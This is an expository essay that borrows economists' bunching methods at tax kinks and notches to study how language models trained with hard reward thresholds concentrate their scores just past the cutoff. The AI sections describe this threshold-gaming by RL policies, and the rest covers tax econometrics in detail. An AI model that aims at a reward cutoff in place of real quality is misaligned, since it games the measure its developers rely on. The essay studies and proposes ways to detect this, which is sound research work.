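# Bunching at tax notches as a model for how AI policies game reward thresholds

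## What do a tax notch and a hard reward threshold have in common?

Bunching is the crowding of people or firms on the favourable side of a cutoff. Economists know it best from tax records. If the tax on an income of 50,000 is much lower than the tax on 50,001, more people report incomes at or just under 50,000 than we would expect from the number reporting incomes further above and below it. By the time the economist Henrik Kleven reviewed this work in *Bunching* (2016), researchers had also studied bunching in social insurance, education, regulation and private-sector prices.

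Many AI developers train language models by scoring their responses, and some give a reward only when the score reaches a fixed value. A small difference in score near that value can therefore decide whether a response gets the full reward or none. This is similar to the taxpayer's situation at 50,000, so it may be possible to study it with the economists' methods.

### Kinks and notches

A cutoff is the value of a measured quantity at which a payoff rule changes. It is a notch if the payoff jumps there, and a kink if only the slope of the payoff changes.

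If a country with a flat 20% income tax raises the rate to 30% only on income above 50,000, it creates a kink. Ordinary income tax brackets work this way. Someone who earns 50,000 pays 10,000 and keeps 40,000, while someone who earns 51,000 pays 10,300 and keeps 40,700. Each unit of income above 50,000 is worth 0.70 after tax instead of 0.80, but nobody ends up poorer by earning more.

Suppose the government had instead charged 22% on the whole income of anyone earning above 50,000. This would create a notch at 50,000. The tax at 50,000 is still 10,000, but at 51,000 it is 11,220, and the earner keeps only 39,780. The last 1,000 of income is in effect taxed at 122%. Take-home pay returns to 40,000 only when income reaches about 51,282. Anyone who earns between 50,000 and that amount could have more money and more free time by earning exactly 50,000.

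The notch gives the stronger incentive even though its rate rises by only two percentage points, compared with ten for the kink. A person who stays at 51,000 pays 1,020 more than under the old flat tax if the cutoff is a notch, and 100 more if it is a kink.

Pakistan's income tax worked much like the invented notch. Each bracket had its own rate, which applied to the whole income, as Waseem describes in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*. A 2008 reform let wage earners use either the notched schedule or a kinked one, whichever was cheaper, which in effect replaced the notches with kinks at different incomes. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, found that the bunching at the old notches disappeared and that any bunching at the new kinks was too small to be statistically significant. But the kinks were new, and people may need time to find them.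 Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, found far more bunching in 1994 than in 1988 at a kink that a 1986 American reform had moved. So the Pakistani reform probably exaggerates the difference between notches and kinks somewhat, but the direction of the difference agrees with the arithmetic.

### Seeing the crowd

The running variable is the quantity that a rule compares with its cutoff. For the tax, it is reported income. To look for bunching, an economist plots a histogram of taxpayers by reported income, using narrow bins.

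Say the invented country has 40,000 taxpayers and the bins are 1,000 wide. Starting at 46,000, the first three bars hold 1,000, 980 and 960 people. The next bar, which ends at the cutoff, jumps to 1,500. The two bars above the cutoff hold only 500 and 760. The gentle decline then resumes with a bar of 880.

A density is the smooth version of such a picture: the share of the population per unit of the running variable. The bar of 1,000 people, for example, amounts to 2.5% of taxpayers per thousand of income. The counterfactual density is the density that would exist if there were no cutoff. Nobody can observe it in ordinary tax data, since the cutoff is there, so economists have to infer it from the bars further away. Here the obvious guess continues the steps of twenty and puts 940, 920 and 900 people in the three disturbed bins. Against that guess, the bar below the cutoff has 560 people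 too many, and the two bars above it lack 420 and 140, which also makes 560. They are presumably the same people, who would have earned a little over 50,000 and now report a little under. (The 500 who remain just above the cutoff are losing money there. Perhaps they have not noticed, or cannot easily change what they earn.)

### A language model at a cutoff

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains it with a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random. Over many trials it settles on a policy, a rule linking situations to actions, that collects more reward. Even in this simple example, the reward has cutoffs, at 68°F and 72°F. The thermostat earns as much at 71.9°F as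 at 70°F, but nothing at 72.1°F.

For a language model, the policy is the model itself, viewed as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Training samples a few responses, assigns each a reward, and adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded kinds more likely. Often the whole response gets a single reward, R(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the complete response. The training objective is then to maximise the expected value of R(x, y) (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*).

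The reward may start from a score given by a judge, which is a model or program that rates responses. In one set-up in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), a fixed language model scores each response from 1 to 10, using the prompt and a reference answer. The researchers rescale this score to between 0 and 1 and use it directly as the reward, so a response with a slightly higher score gets a slightly higher reward.

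A hard gate is a reward rule that pays a bonus only if the score reaches a cutoff. Suppose a response gets a bonus of 1 if it scores at least 0.7, and there is no other reward. With s for the score, the rule is:

r(s) = 1 if s ≥ 0.7, and r(s) = 0 if s < 0.7.

With a hard threshold at 0.70, raising the score from 0.69 to 0.70 lifts the reward from 0 to 1. If the reward were simply the score, the same rise would add 0.01. Raising the score further, from 0.70 to 0.95, doesn't change the thresholded reward. The jump at 0.70 is a notch, whereas a reward that rose with the score up to 0.70 and then stayed flat would have a kink there.

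Developers do use rules like this. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025), a language model predicts a vector of preferences and earns a reward only if the prediction's similarity to the true vector exceeds 0.88. The researchers chose 0.88 by trial. Below 0.80, nearly every prediction passed, so a pass carried little information, and at 0.95 passes were too rare for the training to work. *VLAW* (2026), a robot control project, has a judge watch video frames of each attempt at a task and counts the attempt as a success only if the judge's probability for the answer "yes" is above 0.8.

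Designers usually add a hard threshold because they distrust fine distinctions in the score. *VLAW* found that its judge passed too many failures when simply asked for a yes or no. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) had judges sort work into three grades, found that strong models and human experts agreed less about the middle grade, "partially satisfied", and collapsed the three grades into two. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues more generally that many popular reward models (judges trained to predict people's preferences) give different scores to equally good responses, and that a policy trained on coarser scores can turn out better. A hard threshold may well improve on the raw score and still give the policy an incentive to stop just past the cutoff.

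*H²R* (2026), which concerns mathematical reasoning, uses "hard gate" slightly differently, to mean a check on whether the final answer is correct. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns 0.6 plus 0.1 for each point of a separate reasoning score, up to four points. The jump to 0.6 resembles a notch, and the levelling-off at four points is a kink. But bunching needs a running variable with values close to the cutoff on both sides, such as a judge's score. Correctness is yes-or-no, so answers can't bunch just above this gate.

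### Matching the parts

| | Tax notch | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in the histogram | a taxpayer | a sampled response |
| Running variable | income | the judge's score |
| Payoff rule | the tax schedule | the reward rule |
| Cost of reaching the good side | the cost of earning less | the cost of scoring more |
| Counterfactual density | incomes without the notch | scores without the gate |

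Taxpayers gather below a tax cutoff to avoid the extra tax, whereas responses should gather above a reward cutoff because reaching it brings the bonus.

A taxpayer who would have earned 51,500 and cuts back to 50,000 gives up income that would have been worth the work without the notch. For a policy, one drawback of higher scores is often explicit, because developers commonly subtract from the reward a KL penalty that grows as the policy's responses drift away from those of the model that training started from. Lambert describes the setting that controls the penalty's strength, with larger values keeping the policy closer to its starting point and leaving it less freedom to increase its reward. The combined effect of the bonus and this penalty on the scores can be calculated, much as the taxpayer's choice can.

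The loosest match in the table is between the taxpayer and the response, because a taxpayer can read the schedule and decide what to earn, while a response makes no decisions. Training makes passing responses more common and failing ones rarer, so the histogram of scores changes as though responses had moved across the cutoff. Saying that a policy "aims" at a cutoff is therefore at least a claim about the distribution of its scores, but the model may or may not represent the cutoff in any way.

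Taxpayers have imperfect control over their incomes, and language models have imperfect control over their scores. Saez pointed out that people who can't control their incomes exactly will form a hump around a kink rather than a spike, and that the hump narrows as their control improves. A language model draws its responses partly at random, so its scores would probably spread out above 0.7 as well. The bottom row of the table shows an advantage of the AI case. A developer can train a second copy of a model without the gate and look at its scores, whereas economists can't observe what incomes in Pakistan would have been without the notches.

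### Two reasons to look at a cutoff

*Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) and *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) developed bunching estimation to study sorting, because the number of people who bunch at a threshold helps show how strongly people respond to taxes. *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2008) developed a test to rule sorting out, because it can bias studies that measure a programme's effect by comparing people just above a cutoff with people just below it.

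A regression discontinuity design compares people just on either side of a programme's cutoff. It works if the two groups are alike apart from the programme, and it can fail if some people arranged to be on the side they wanted. McCrary's 2007 working paper illustrates the danger with a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give a drug to everyone in room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If patients find out, some will slip into room A, so it becomes crowded and the comparison is no longer random. McCrary's test checks for similar crowding at a cutoff, where the density jumps because surprisingly many people barely qualify and surprisingly few barely miss. This crowd forms on the qualifying side, as expected at a hard gate.

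According to *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a World Bank beginner's guide by Pierre Bachas, Florence Kondylis and John Loeser, regression discontinuity assumes that the observed and counterfactual distributions are the same, while bunching drops that assumption and estimates the difference between them. A developer with a gated policy could use both methods, the first to test whether the density of scores jumps at 0.7 and the second to estimate how many responses are there because of the gate.

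Some evidence suggests that a hard reward threshold affects how scores are distributed above it. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned to draw a box around an object in an image. Each box was scored from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct box. One model trained on a pass/fail reward with a cutoff at 0.75, and another trained on the overlap score itself. Both exceeded 0.75 in about 63% of cases, but the pass/fail model exceeded 0.9 in only 24%, compared with about 39% for the other. By subtraction, about 39% of the pass/fail model's boxes scored between 0.75 and 0.9, compared with about 24% of the other model's.

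That looks like bunching just past the cutoff, but two points on a curve show much less than a histogram would. The two models also used different learning algorithms, which may account for part of the gap. We can't tell from these numbers whether the policy concentrates at 0.75 or merely stopped improving somewhere beyond it, where better boxes earned no more reward. Economists face a similar problem with tax returns, where they have much larger samples but can't remove the cutoff and try again. Can their methods also show whether a trained policy aims at a cutoff, and how strongly?

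## How does a rational agent respond to a kink or a notch?

A crowd at a cutoff may be large because people respond strongly to incentives, or because many would have been close to the cutoff anyway. To tell the two apart, economists start with a model of a taxpayer who knows the tax schedule and can choose any income. Saez used such a model for kinks, Kleven and Waseem extended it to notches, and most later work uses their version.

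### Choosing an income under a flat tax

The people in the model differ only in ability, n. Each of them picks the pre-tax income z that maximises

u = z − T(z) − [n/(1 + 1/e)] · (z/n)^(1 + 1/e)

T(z) is the tax on an income of z, so z − T(z) is the money the person keeps. The last term is the cost, in money, of the effort needed to earn z. It rises increasingly fast with income, and at any given income it is smaller for a more able person.

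Under a flat tax at rate t, one more unit of income brings in 1 − t after tax and costs (z/n)^(1/e) in effort. The person stops where the two are equal, at

z = n(1 − t)^e

Ability, n, is the income z that someone would earn with no tax. The constant e is the elasticity. If the share of each extra unit of income that people keep falls by 1%, their income falls by about e%. Someone with an ability of 50,000 who faces a 20% tax earns about 49,400 if e is 0.05 and about 47,300 if e is 0.25.

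The formula assumes that a windfall doesn't change how much anyone works, which simplifies the algebra but is probably not quite true. Tax records also contain only reported income, so "effort" has to include the work of hiding income as well as earning it, and a high elasticity may mean that evasion is easy. For this reason, Slemrod (2013) warns in *Buenas notches* that an elasticity measured under lax enforcement may not apply where enforcement is strict.

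A flat tax scales everyone's income by the same factor, (1 − t)^e. If abilities have a smooth distribution, so do incomes, and any spike must have another cause.

### The response to a kink

Suppose the government raises the tax rate from t₀ to t₁ on income above a cutoff z*. People who would have earned less than z* earn the same as before. People well above z* cut back a little but stay above it. People who would choose to earn more than z* at the old rate but less than z* at the new one all earn exactly z*.

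The marginal buncher is the ablest person who stops there. Call the income they give up Δz. At the old rate they would have earned z* + Δz = n(1 − t₀)^e, and at the new rate their best choice is exactly z* = n(1 − t₁)^e. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

1 + Δz/z* = [(1 − t₀)/(1 − t₁)]^e

and for a small change in the rate, Δt = t₁ − t₀, this is close to

Δz/z* ≈ e · Δt/(1 − t₀)

At the invented kink where the rate rises from 20% to 30% at 50,000, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a response of about 1,560 by the short formula and 1,700 by the exact one. The short formula is already about 8% too low here, and Mavrokonstantis (2022), in *Optimization Theory Behind the bunching Package*, advises against using it for large kinks.

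People respond to the proportional change in the share they keep. Saez points out that raising the tax rate from 0 to 10% should therefore have the same effect as raising it from 90% to 91%, since each removes a tenth of what the earner keeps.

Everyone who would have earned between z* and z* + Δz ends up at the kink. Their number, B, is roughly the height of the counterfactual density at the cutoff times the width of that range:

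B ≈ h₀(z*) · Δz

In the invented country, about 1,550 people would have earned between 50,000 and 51,700, so they should all bunch at 50,000. An economist works backwards, using the number of people who bunch to estimate Δz, and then Δz to estimate e. If e is zero, nobody changes their income, so there is no bunching.

### The dominated region

Just above the invented notch at 50,000, people could have more money and more free time by earning less. Economists call such a range the dominated region. For example, suppose the average tax rate rises from 10% to 12.5% at 400,000. Someone who earns 400,000 pays 40,000 and keeps 360,000. Earning one unit more adds about 10,000 to the tax bill. To keep 360,000 at the higher rate, they would have to earn 360,000/0.875, or about 411,400, so the dominated region is about 11,400 wide.

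The dominated region therefore runs from 400,000 to 411,400. With Δt as the rise in the average rate, its width is

Δt · z*/(1 − t − Δt) = 0.025 × 400,000/0.875 ≈ 11,400

The elasticity doesn't appear in this formula because anyone who likes money and dislikes effort is better off outside the dominated region. So even people with an elasticity of zero, who would ignore any kink, should leave the region.

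### The marginal buncher at a notch

Some people who would have earned more than 411,400 also do better at the cutoff. They would keep more money above it, but not enough to make up for the extra effort. The marginal buncher is now the person who is indifferent between earning z* and earning z_I = n(1 − t − Δt)^e, the best income beyond the notch. This is the income they would choose if the higher rate applied at every income level.

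Kleven and Waseem set the utilities of the two options equal. With x = Δz/z*, their condition for a change in the average rate is

1/(1 + x) − [1/(1 + 1/e)] · [1/(1 + x)]^(1 + 1/e) − [1/(1 + e)] · [1 − Δt/(1 − t)]^(1 + e) = 0

Each term is a fraction of the take-home pay that the marginal buncher would have had without the notch. The first is the money they keep at the cutoff, and the second is the cost of their effort there. The third is the value to them of the best income beyond the notch, after tax and the cost of effort. If crossing the cutoff also triggers a fixed charge F, the first term grows by a factor of 1 + F/[(1 − t)z*], because avoiding the charge makes the cutoff more attractive. The equation can't be solved for e algebraically, but a computer can solve it numerically.

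With an elasticity of 0.25, the marginal buncher at the 400,000 notch lowers their income to the cutoff by about 57,300, from the 457,300 they would have earned without the notch. With the notch, their best income above the cutoff is about 454,100, which leaves them 397,300 after tax. At the cutoff they keep 360,000. The difference of 37,300 equals the value they place on avoiding the extra effort, so they are indifferent between the two incomes.

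People slightly less able than the marginal buncher choose the cutoff of 400,000, while those slightly more able choose incomes just above 454,100, since income rises with ability. Nobody chooses an income between the two, so the distribution should have a hole there. A kink leaves no such hole, because people slightly too able to bunch at it choose incomes just above it.

The table compares this notch with a kink at the same income and the same two rates. "Response" is the income the marginal buncher gives up.

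| Elasticity | Response to the kink | Response to the notch | Upper edge of the notch's hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11,400 | 411,400 |
| 0.05 | 560 | 27,000 | 426,400 |
| 0.25 | 2,800 | 57,300 | 454,100 |

*Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2022) proves that the elasticity can be found from the upper edge of the hole alone, without counting the bunchers. But this works only if everyone chooses their income without error, because a few stray taxpayers in the hole are enough to hide its edge.

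The upper edge of the gap also blurs if people have different elasticities. Those with an elasticity near zero reappear just above 411,400, and more elastic people reappear higher up. The density therefore climbs gradually above the dominated region, which is the only range that should be empty whatever the mix of elasticities. The number of people bunched at the cutoff, divided by the height of the counterfactual density, gives the average response instead of a single person's.

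### People who stay where they shouldn't

In real tax records, as at the invented notch, some people stay in the dominated region. Kleven and Waseem use them to measure friction, which is anything that keeps people from their best choice. Nobody in the model wants to be in that region, so friction must be keeping them there.

Let a be the number of people in the dominated region divided by the number who would be there without the notch. If friction holds back the same share of everyone who would like to bunch, then the observed crowd is only 1 − a times its frictionless size, and

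frictionless bunching = observed bunching/(1 − a)

Suppose that without the notch there would be one taxpayer for every 100 of income around 400,000. The dominated region would then hold about 114 people. If 57 remain there despite the notch, a is 0.5, and the correction doubles a crowd of 135 at the cutoff to 270. That corresponds to an income response of 27,000 and an elasticity of 0.05.

Without the correction for friction, the same crowd of 135 would imply a response of 13,500 and an elasticity of about 0.005, a tenth of the true one. If friction had held back 60% of people, the crowd would have been 108 and the apparent response 10,800. No elasticity could explain that response, because it is narrower than the dominated region. Friction can be even stronger in practice, with a at about 0.9 among Pakistani wage earners.

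The weak assumption is that a is constant from the cutoff to the marginal buncher. People who start further above the cutoff gain less by moving to it. With an elasticity of 0.05, the gain is about 10,000 for someone just past 400,000, about 7,900 at the end of the dominated region, and zero at 427,000. If changing income costs everyone 5,000 in time and trouble, everyone still leaves the dominated region, so a is zero and the formula makes no correction. But people who would have earned between about 418,000 and 427,000 don't move, and they are a third of those who would otherwise have bunched.

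For this reason, Waseem describes the corrected figure as a lower bound. It is exact if each person's adjustment cost is either zero or prohibitive and the share of people facing each is the same at every income. For an upper bound, he and Kleven assume that friction explains everyone who remains between the cutoff and the point where the observed density rejoins the counterfactual one. The response is then the distance between those two points. If elasticities differ, this is the response of the most elastic people, which overstates the average response.

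Waseem considers two further complications. The first is that higher earnings this year may lead to better pay later, so someone near the top of the dominated region, who gives up almost no money by being there, may sensibly stay. This shrinks the dominated region but doesn't eliminate it, so an economist can check the result by measuring a over a narrower range next to the cutoff. The second is that people might stop work or leave the tax system altogether, though someone who would have earned 400,100 has little reason to do either, because they lose almost nothing by moving to 400,000.

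The correction also doesn't account for people who try to reach the cutoff and miss. They spread the bunching out around the cutoff rather than reducing it. The bunching in Pakistan was sharp, so Kleven and Waseem could largely ignore this.

Some notches have no dominated region. If the tax fell at 400,000 instead of rising, people below that point would have to work more to reach the lower tax. Because staying below takes less work, it would never be worse in every respect, and people with an elasticity of zero would not move. A hard gate has this shape whenever higher scores are harder to produce. The indifference argument still applies, but no range of failing scores has to be empty even without friction, so a developer can't measure friction by counting the responses in such a range.

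### Why a small elasticity can produce a large crowd

Someone with an elasticity of 0.05 hardly responds to ordinary taxes. If the tax on every extra unit rose from zero to 10%, their income would fall by about half a percent. At the notch, the marginal buncher with this elasticity gives up more than 6% of their income.

As with the invented notch, the small rise in the rate understates the incentive. Someone who earns 427,000 instead of 400,000 pays 13,400 more tax on 27,000 more income, a rate of 49%. An economist who applied the small-kink formula to this notch would estimate an elasticity of about 2.4, nearly fifty times the true value.

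There is a middle way that needs no particular utility function. It treats the notch as a kink, but with the tax rate that people implicitly face between the cutoff and the marginal buncher's old income. This gives Waseem an approximate formula:

e ≈ (Δz/z*)²/[Δt/(1 − t)]

For the response of 27,000, the formula gives 0.16, still three times too high. It overstates the elasticity because the notch produces a larger response than a real kink with the same implicit rate, where the marginal buncher would prefer to stay above the cutoff. Mavrokonstantis's variant gives roughly half as much, about 0.08. Both formulas square the response, and that relationship is a better guide than their exact values. Doubling the response to a notch implies about four times the elasticity, so a moderate error in measuring the bunching becomes a serious error in e.

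### What a notch costs

The marginal buncher with an elasticity of 0.25 is equally well off at 400,000 and at 454,100, but would pay 40,000 in tax at the cutoff and about 56,800 at the higher income. If they choose the cutoff, the government loses about 16,800 and nobody gains it. *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* also concludes from Pakistani data that notches are inefficient, because they cause large responses even among people with small elasticities.

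Slemrod argues more generally that a tax that jumps at a notch breaks a rule derived by the economist James Mirrlees. If a government can shape its income tax freely, the best schedule never takes more than 100% of an extra unit of income. Nobody would choose to earn in a range where it did, so the government could get the same outcome with a rate of at most 100%.

His clearest illustration is the American Gas Guzzler Tax, which applies to new cars with poor fuel economy and falls in steps as fuel economy improves. A carmaker just short of the next step can save about $800 per car, on average, by adding a tenth of a mile per gallon, while one in the middle of a step saves nothing from the same improvement. The benefit to everyone else rises smoothly with fuel economy, so the first incentive is too large and the second too small. Slemrod and James Sallee calculated that the steps saved carmakers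 an average of $4,720 in tax per extra mile per gallon, when the environmental benefit justified $800. The small changes carmakers made to reach the next step cost more than they were worth to society.

Slemrod accepts that a government that can't use a flexible schedule may do better with a notch than with a single flat rate. Alan Blinder and Harvey Rosen had argued that subsidizing only charitable gifts above a certain size could work better than subsidizing every gift, because the government would spend less on donations that people would have made anyway.

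Otherwise, he thinks, notches are justified only if they are cheaper to administer or easier to notice. A few categories are simpler to administer than a continuous scale, and disputes arise only near the boundaries, although people there will argue harder. His example is letter grades, where only students close to the next grade have a reason to complain. He found little evidence on whether people notice notches more readily. He estimates that at least half of the undergraduates starting his public finance class believe that the kinks in the American income tax are notches, and that about a quarter still believe it at the end. A smooth schedule can also be practical. In 2010 the German marginal rate rose continuously from 14% to 24% between incomes of about 8,000 and 13,500 euros.

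Bunching can be a good sign. Hungerman (2021), in *Tax Evasion, Efficiency, and Bunching in the Presence of Enforcement Notches*, imagines a government that checks income strictly up to some level, perhaps because employers report it, and tolerates evasion beyond that. Taxpayers who earn more report exactly that level. Extra work doesn't raise their tax, so the tax doesn't discourage them from working, and in his simulations notches with more bunching could produce higher welfare. This argument doesn't apply to the notch at 400,000, where people bunch by earning less to avoid a higher rate. The amount of bunching therefore can't show how much harm a cutoff does unless we also know what people did to bunch there.

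## How is bunching measured, and what can the estimate identify?

Economists usually estimate the counterfactual density with a method from *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty and colleagues, 2011), a study of Danish tax records. Kleven and Waseem adapted the method to notches.

### Fitting a curve around the cutoff

Suppose a histogram has fifteen bins, each 1,000 wide, around a notch. The first five bins hold 100 people each. The next two, just below the cutoff, hold 130 and 180. The three bins just above the cutoff hold 40, 60 and 90, and the last five hold 100 each.

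The economist marks a window around the cutoff, here the five uneven bins, and fits a polynomial to the rest:

c_j = β₀ + β₁z_j + … + β_q(z_j)^q + Σ γ_i · 1[j = i] + error

Here c_j is the number of people in bin j, z_j is the income at its midpoint, and q is the order of the polynomial. The sum runs over the bins in the window. Because each of those bins has its own γ, the bins can't affect the curve, and each γ is the gap between its bin's count and the curve.

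All the outer bins hold 100 people, so the curve is flat at 100 across the window. The gaps are +30 and +80 below the cutoff, and −60, −40 and −10 above it, so the excess mass and the missing mass are both 110 people. Dividing 110 by 100 people per bin gives 1.1 bins, so the average response is about 1,100, before any correction for people whom friction keeps above the cutoff.

The lower end of the window is usually easy to choose by eye, because the count starts to rise there. The upper end is harder, because the missing mass fades out gradually. Kleven and Waseem move the upper end outwards until the excess and missing masses are equal, since everyone in the excess mass should have come from above the cutoff. The first three rows of the table use this method with a flat line. The last three rows show what happens if the window is too narrow, so that the bins of 130 and 90 count as ordinary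 ones.

| Bins left out of the fit | Order of polynomial | Excess mass | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130, 180, 40 | 0 (flat) | 118 | 56 |
| 130, 180, 40, 60 | 0 | 112 | 98 |
| 130, 180, 40, 60, 90 | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| 180, 40, 60 | 0 | 78 | 103 |
| 180, 40, 60 | 3 | 74 | 108 |
| 180, 40, 60 | 5 | 67 | 113 |

With the correct window, the polynomial's order makes no difference here, because every polynomial fits the ten equal bins with a flat line. With the narrow window, a more flexible polynomial bends up towards the 130, which raises the counterfactual under the crowd and makes the crowd look smaller. The narrow window lowers the estimated response from 1,100 to about 770 with a flat line and 600 with a fifth-order polynomial. The elasticity at a notch varies roughly with the square of the response, so an estimate of 600 would make the elasticity about 70% too low.

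The imbalance between 67 and 113 is a warning that the counterfactual may be wrong, but a counterfactual that balances can be wrong too. The five bins in the window hold 500 people, so any counterfactual that puts 500 people there will balance. For example, if the true counterfactual numbers were 110, 120, 100, 90 and 80, the excess and missing masses would both be 80.

Economists usually get the standard error from a bootstrap. They take the differences between the outer bins and the fitted curve, draw from them at random, and add the draws to the curve to make a new histogram. They repeat the estimate on hundreds of such histograms and see how much it varies. In this example the outer bins lie exactly on the curve, so every new histogram is the same and the standard error is zero. That is too optimistic, because the estimate depends on whether the curve is right inside the window, and the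 bootstrap only measures how closely it fits outside.

A kink has no missing mass of this kind, because everyone above it earns a little less and the whole upper part of the histogram shifts left. Chetty and colleagues therefore scale up the counterfactual above the kink by a constant proportion to make the total number of people correct. Goff (2026), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, objects that this makes little sense. Suppose half of all taxpayers would earn less than the kink under the lower rate, and 1% bunch. The method then implies that, above the kink, the density under the higher rate is 0.98 times the density under the lower one. Only the tax change distinguishes the kink from other incomes, so the same ratio ought to hold below it. But the ratio there would have to be 1.02 for the total number of people to be correct. The method can be repaired, but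 it still relies on a polynomial whose height inside the window may depend mostly on bins far from it.

### When the crowd spreads out

In the narrow-window example, some of the bunching fell outside the window and distorted the curve. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, argue that this problem is common because most people can't choose their income exactly. In their model, a taxpayer picks from a scattered set of incomes, such as the pay from a few available jobs or shifts. They call the average distance between neighbouring incomes the lumpiness, μ.

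Someone whose ideal income is z* will take an option at z only if no other option is closer to z*. Under a flat tax, and with options scattered at random, the probability density of ending up at z is

g(z) = (1/μ) · exp(−2|z − z*|/μ)

People who want to be exactly at a kink form a sharp peak at z* with long tails on both sides. At a notch, most people who bunch are below the cutoff, and the density above it is low but not zero because some people's next option is too far away. Real histograms often have these shapes.

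The spreading doesn't change how many taxpayers bunch. If the economist knew the counterfactual densities, adding up all the excess mass would still give the right elasticity. But the tails extend beyond the window excluded from the fit, so they raise the fitted curve.

Anagol and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of 100,000 taxpayers facing a kink at 300,000, where the tax rate rises from 10% to 20%. They set the true elasticity at 0.3 and the average distance between options at 10,000, and let an algorithm choose each window. The conventional method gave an average elasticity of 0.243, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 10% of the time. Their method, which estimates the elasticity and the lumpiness together, gave an average of 0.307, and its intervals contained the true value 95.3% of the time.

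Elasticity and lumpiness can be estimated separately because a higher elasticity makes more taxpayers bunch, while greater lumpiness spreads the same number more widely around the kink. When applied to South African tax records for small businesses, the method gave elasticities of 0.2 to 0.5 at the middle and upper kinks, about twice the conventional estimates. Businesses that paid a tax practitioner bunched more tightly than other businesses, but the conventional elasticities did not show this difference.

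The simulation favours the new method because the data came from the model that method assumes. It is good evidence that the conventional method can fail badly, but weaker evidence that the new one would do as well if friction took another form. The new method also assumes that the distribution of abilities follows a polynomial, so it still has to guess the underlying density where people bunch.

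### Why any elasticity fits a kink

Without any friction, everyone who wanted to be at the kink would be exactly there, and an economist could count them perfectly. The economist still couldn't work out the elasticity from the histogram alone.

In the invented example, the tax rate rises from 20% to 30% at a kink at 50,000, and about 1,550 people bunch there. Below 50,000, the histogram is the same as the counterfactual because the higher rate doesn't apply. Above 50,000, everyone has reduced their income by the same percentage. Undoing that reduction shifts the upper part of the histogram to the right, without stretching it if income is on a logarithmic scale. This opens a gap just above 50,000, which the 1,550 bunchers must fill because their incomes would have been in that range without the kink.

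Nobody knows how far to slide it. The higher the elasticity, the wider the gap and the more thinly the bunchers are spread across it.

| Elasticity | Width of the gap | People in the gap per 1,000 of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 670 | 2,300 |
| 0.25 | 1,700 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 3,450 | 450 |
| 1 | 7,140 | 220 |

All four rows produce exactly the same histogram once the kink is in place. We prefer 0.25 because the bins on either side of the gap hold about 900 people, and we expect the density to continue smoothly through the gap. The kink has removed the evidence that could confirm this expectation.

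Blomquist and Newey proved in *The Bunching Estimator Cannot Identify the Taxable Income Elasticity* (2017) that if the counterfactual density can be any continuous curve, every positive elasticity is compatible with the data. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, constructs pairs of populations that have different elasticities but identical distributions of recorded income, so no estimator could distinguish them even with unlimited data.

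Existing methods avoid the problem by assuming a shape for the density. Chetty and colleagues' formula for the elasticity treats the density as constant across the gap, while Saez's treats it as a straight line between the heights on either side. Bertanha and colleagues point out that it is circular to defend such assumptions on the grounds that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. The gap is short only if the elasticity is small, and the elasticity is what the economist is trying to find out. Using several kinks doesn't solve the problem either, since the density could have a different shape at each one.

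A notch is different because it leaves a hole in the distribution. Each elasticity implies a different income at the upper edge of that hole, as at the earlier notch at 400,000. Adding or removing people of a given ability changes the height of the histogram but not the position of the edge. So the estimate of the elasticity doesn't depend on the unseen density, as long as there are some people at every level of ability.

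A kink where the tax rate falls can also identify the elasticity, although an ordinary one, where it rises, can't.

The hole is easily obscured. In the fifteen-bin histogram, the bins above the notch hold 40, 60 and 90 people, so the hole has no clear edge. Goff suggests checking whether people bunch sharply at the cutoff. If they are spread out around it and there is no hole, friction may explain both. If everyone bunches exactly at the cutoff and there is still no hole, the model is probably wrong. The model assumes that the people who move down to the notch are exactly those who would otherwise have earned less than some fixed amount, which can fail if people differ in how they respond to taxes. An economist could try to remove the effects of friction first, but there is no agreed way to do that.

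### Limiting the unseen density

The non-identification result allows the density in the gap to be arbitrarily high or low. Few economists would believe that the density happens to spike, or fall almost to zero, exactly where the government placed a kink. Assumptions weaker than a straight line can rule out these extremes, and the resulting range of elasticities shows how much the estimate depends on the straight-line assumption.

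Bertanha and colleagues limit how steep the density can be. Suppose that, on a logarithmic income scale, the density has the same height f on both sides of the gap, and that its slope never exceeds M in either direction. If a share B of taxpayers bunch, and D is the logarithm of (1 − t₀)/(1 − t₁), the elasticity must lie between

2[√(f² + MB) − f]/(MD) and 2[f − √(f² − MB)]/(MD)

For the lower limit, the density rises as steeply as allowed to the middle of the gap and then falls, so the bunchers fit into the narrowest possible space. For the upper limit, it falls and then rises. As M approaches zero, both limits approach B/(fD), the estimate for a constant density. If M is at least f²/B, the density can fall to zero inside the gap. The gap could then be arbitrarily wide, so the elasticity has no upper limit.

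They applied this to the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American programme that tops up the earnings of low-income workers. Saez had studied the same credit using the straight-line assumption. For parents of one child, the credit grows by 34 cents for each extra dollar they earn, until their earnings reach $8,580 in 2008 prices. It then stops growing, which creates a kink. The data are tax returns from 1995 to 2004.

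| Parents of one child | Straight line | Slope up to 0.5 | Slope up to 1 | Censored regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.32 | 0.30 to 0.36 | 0.28 to 0.45 | 0.28 |
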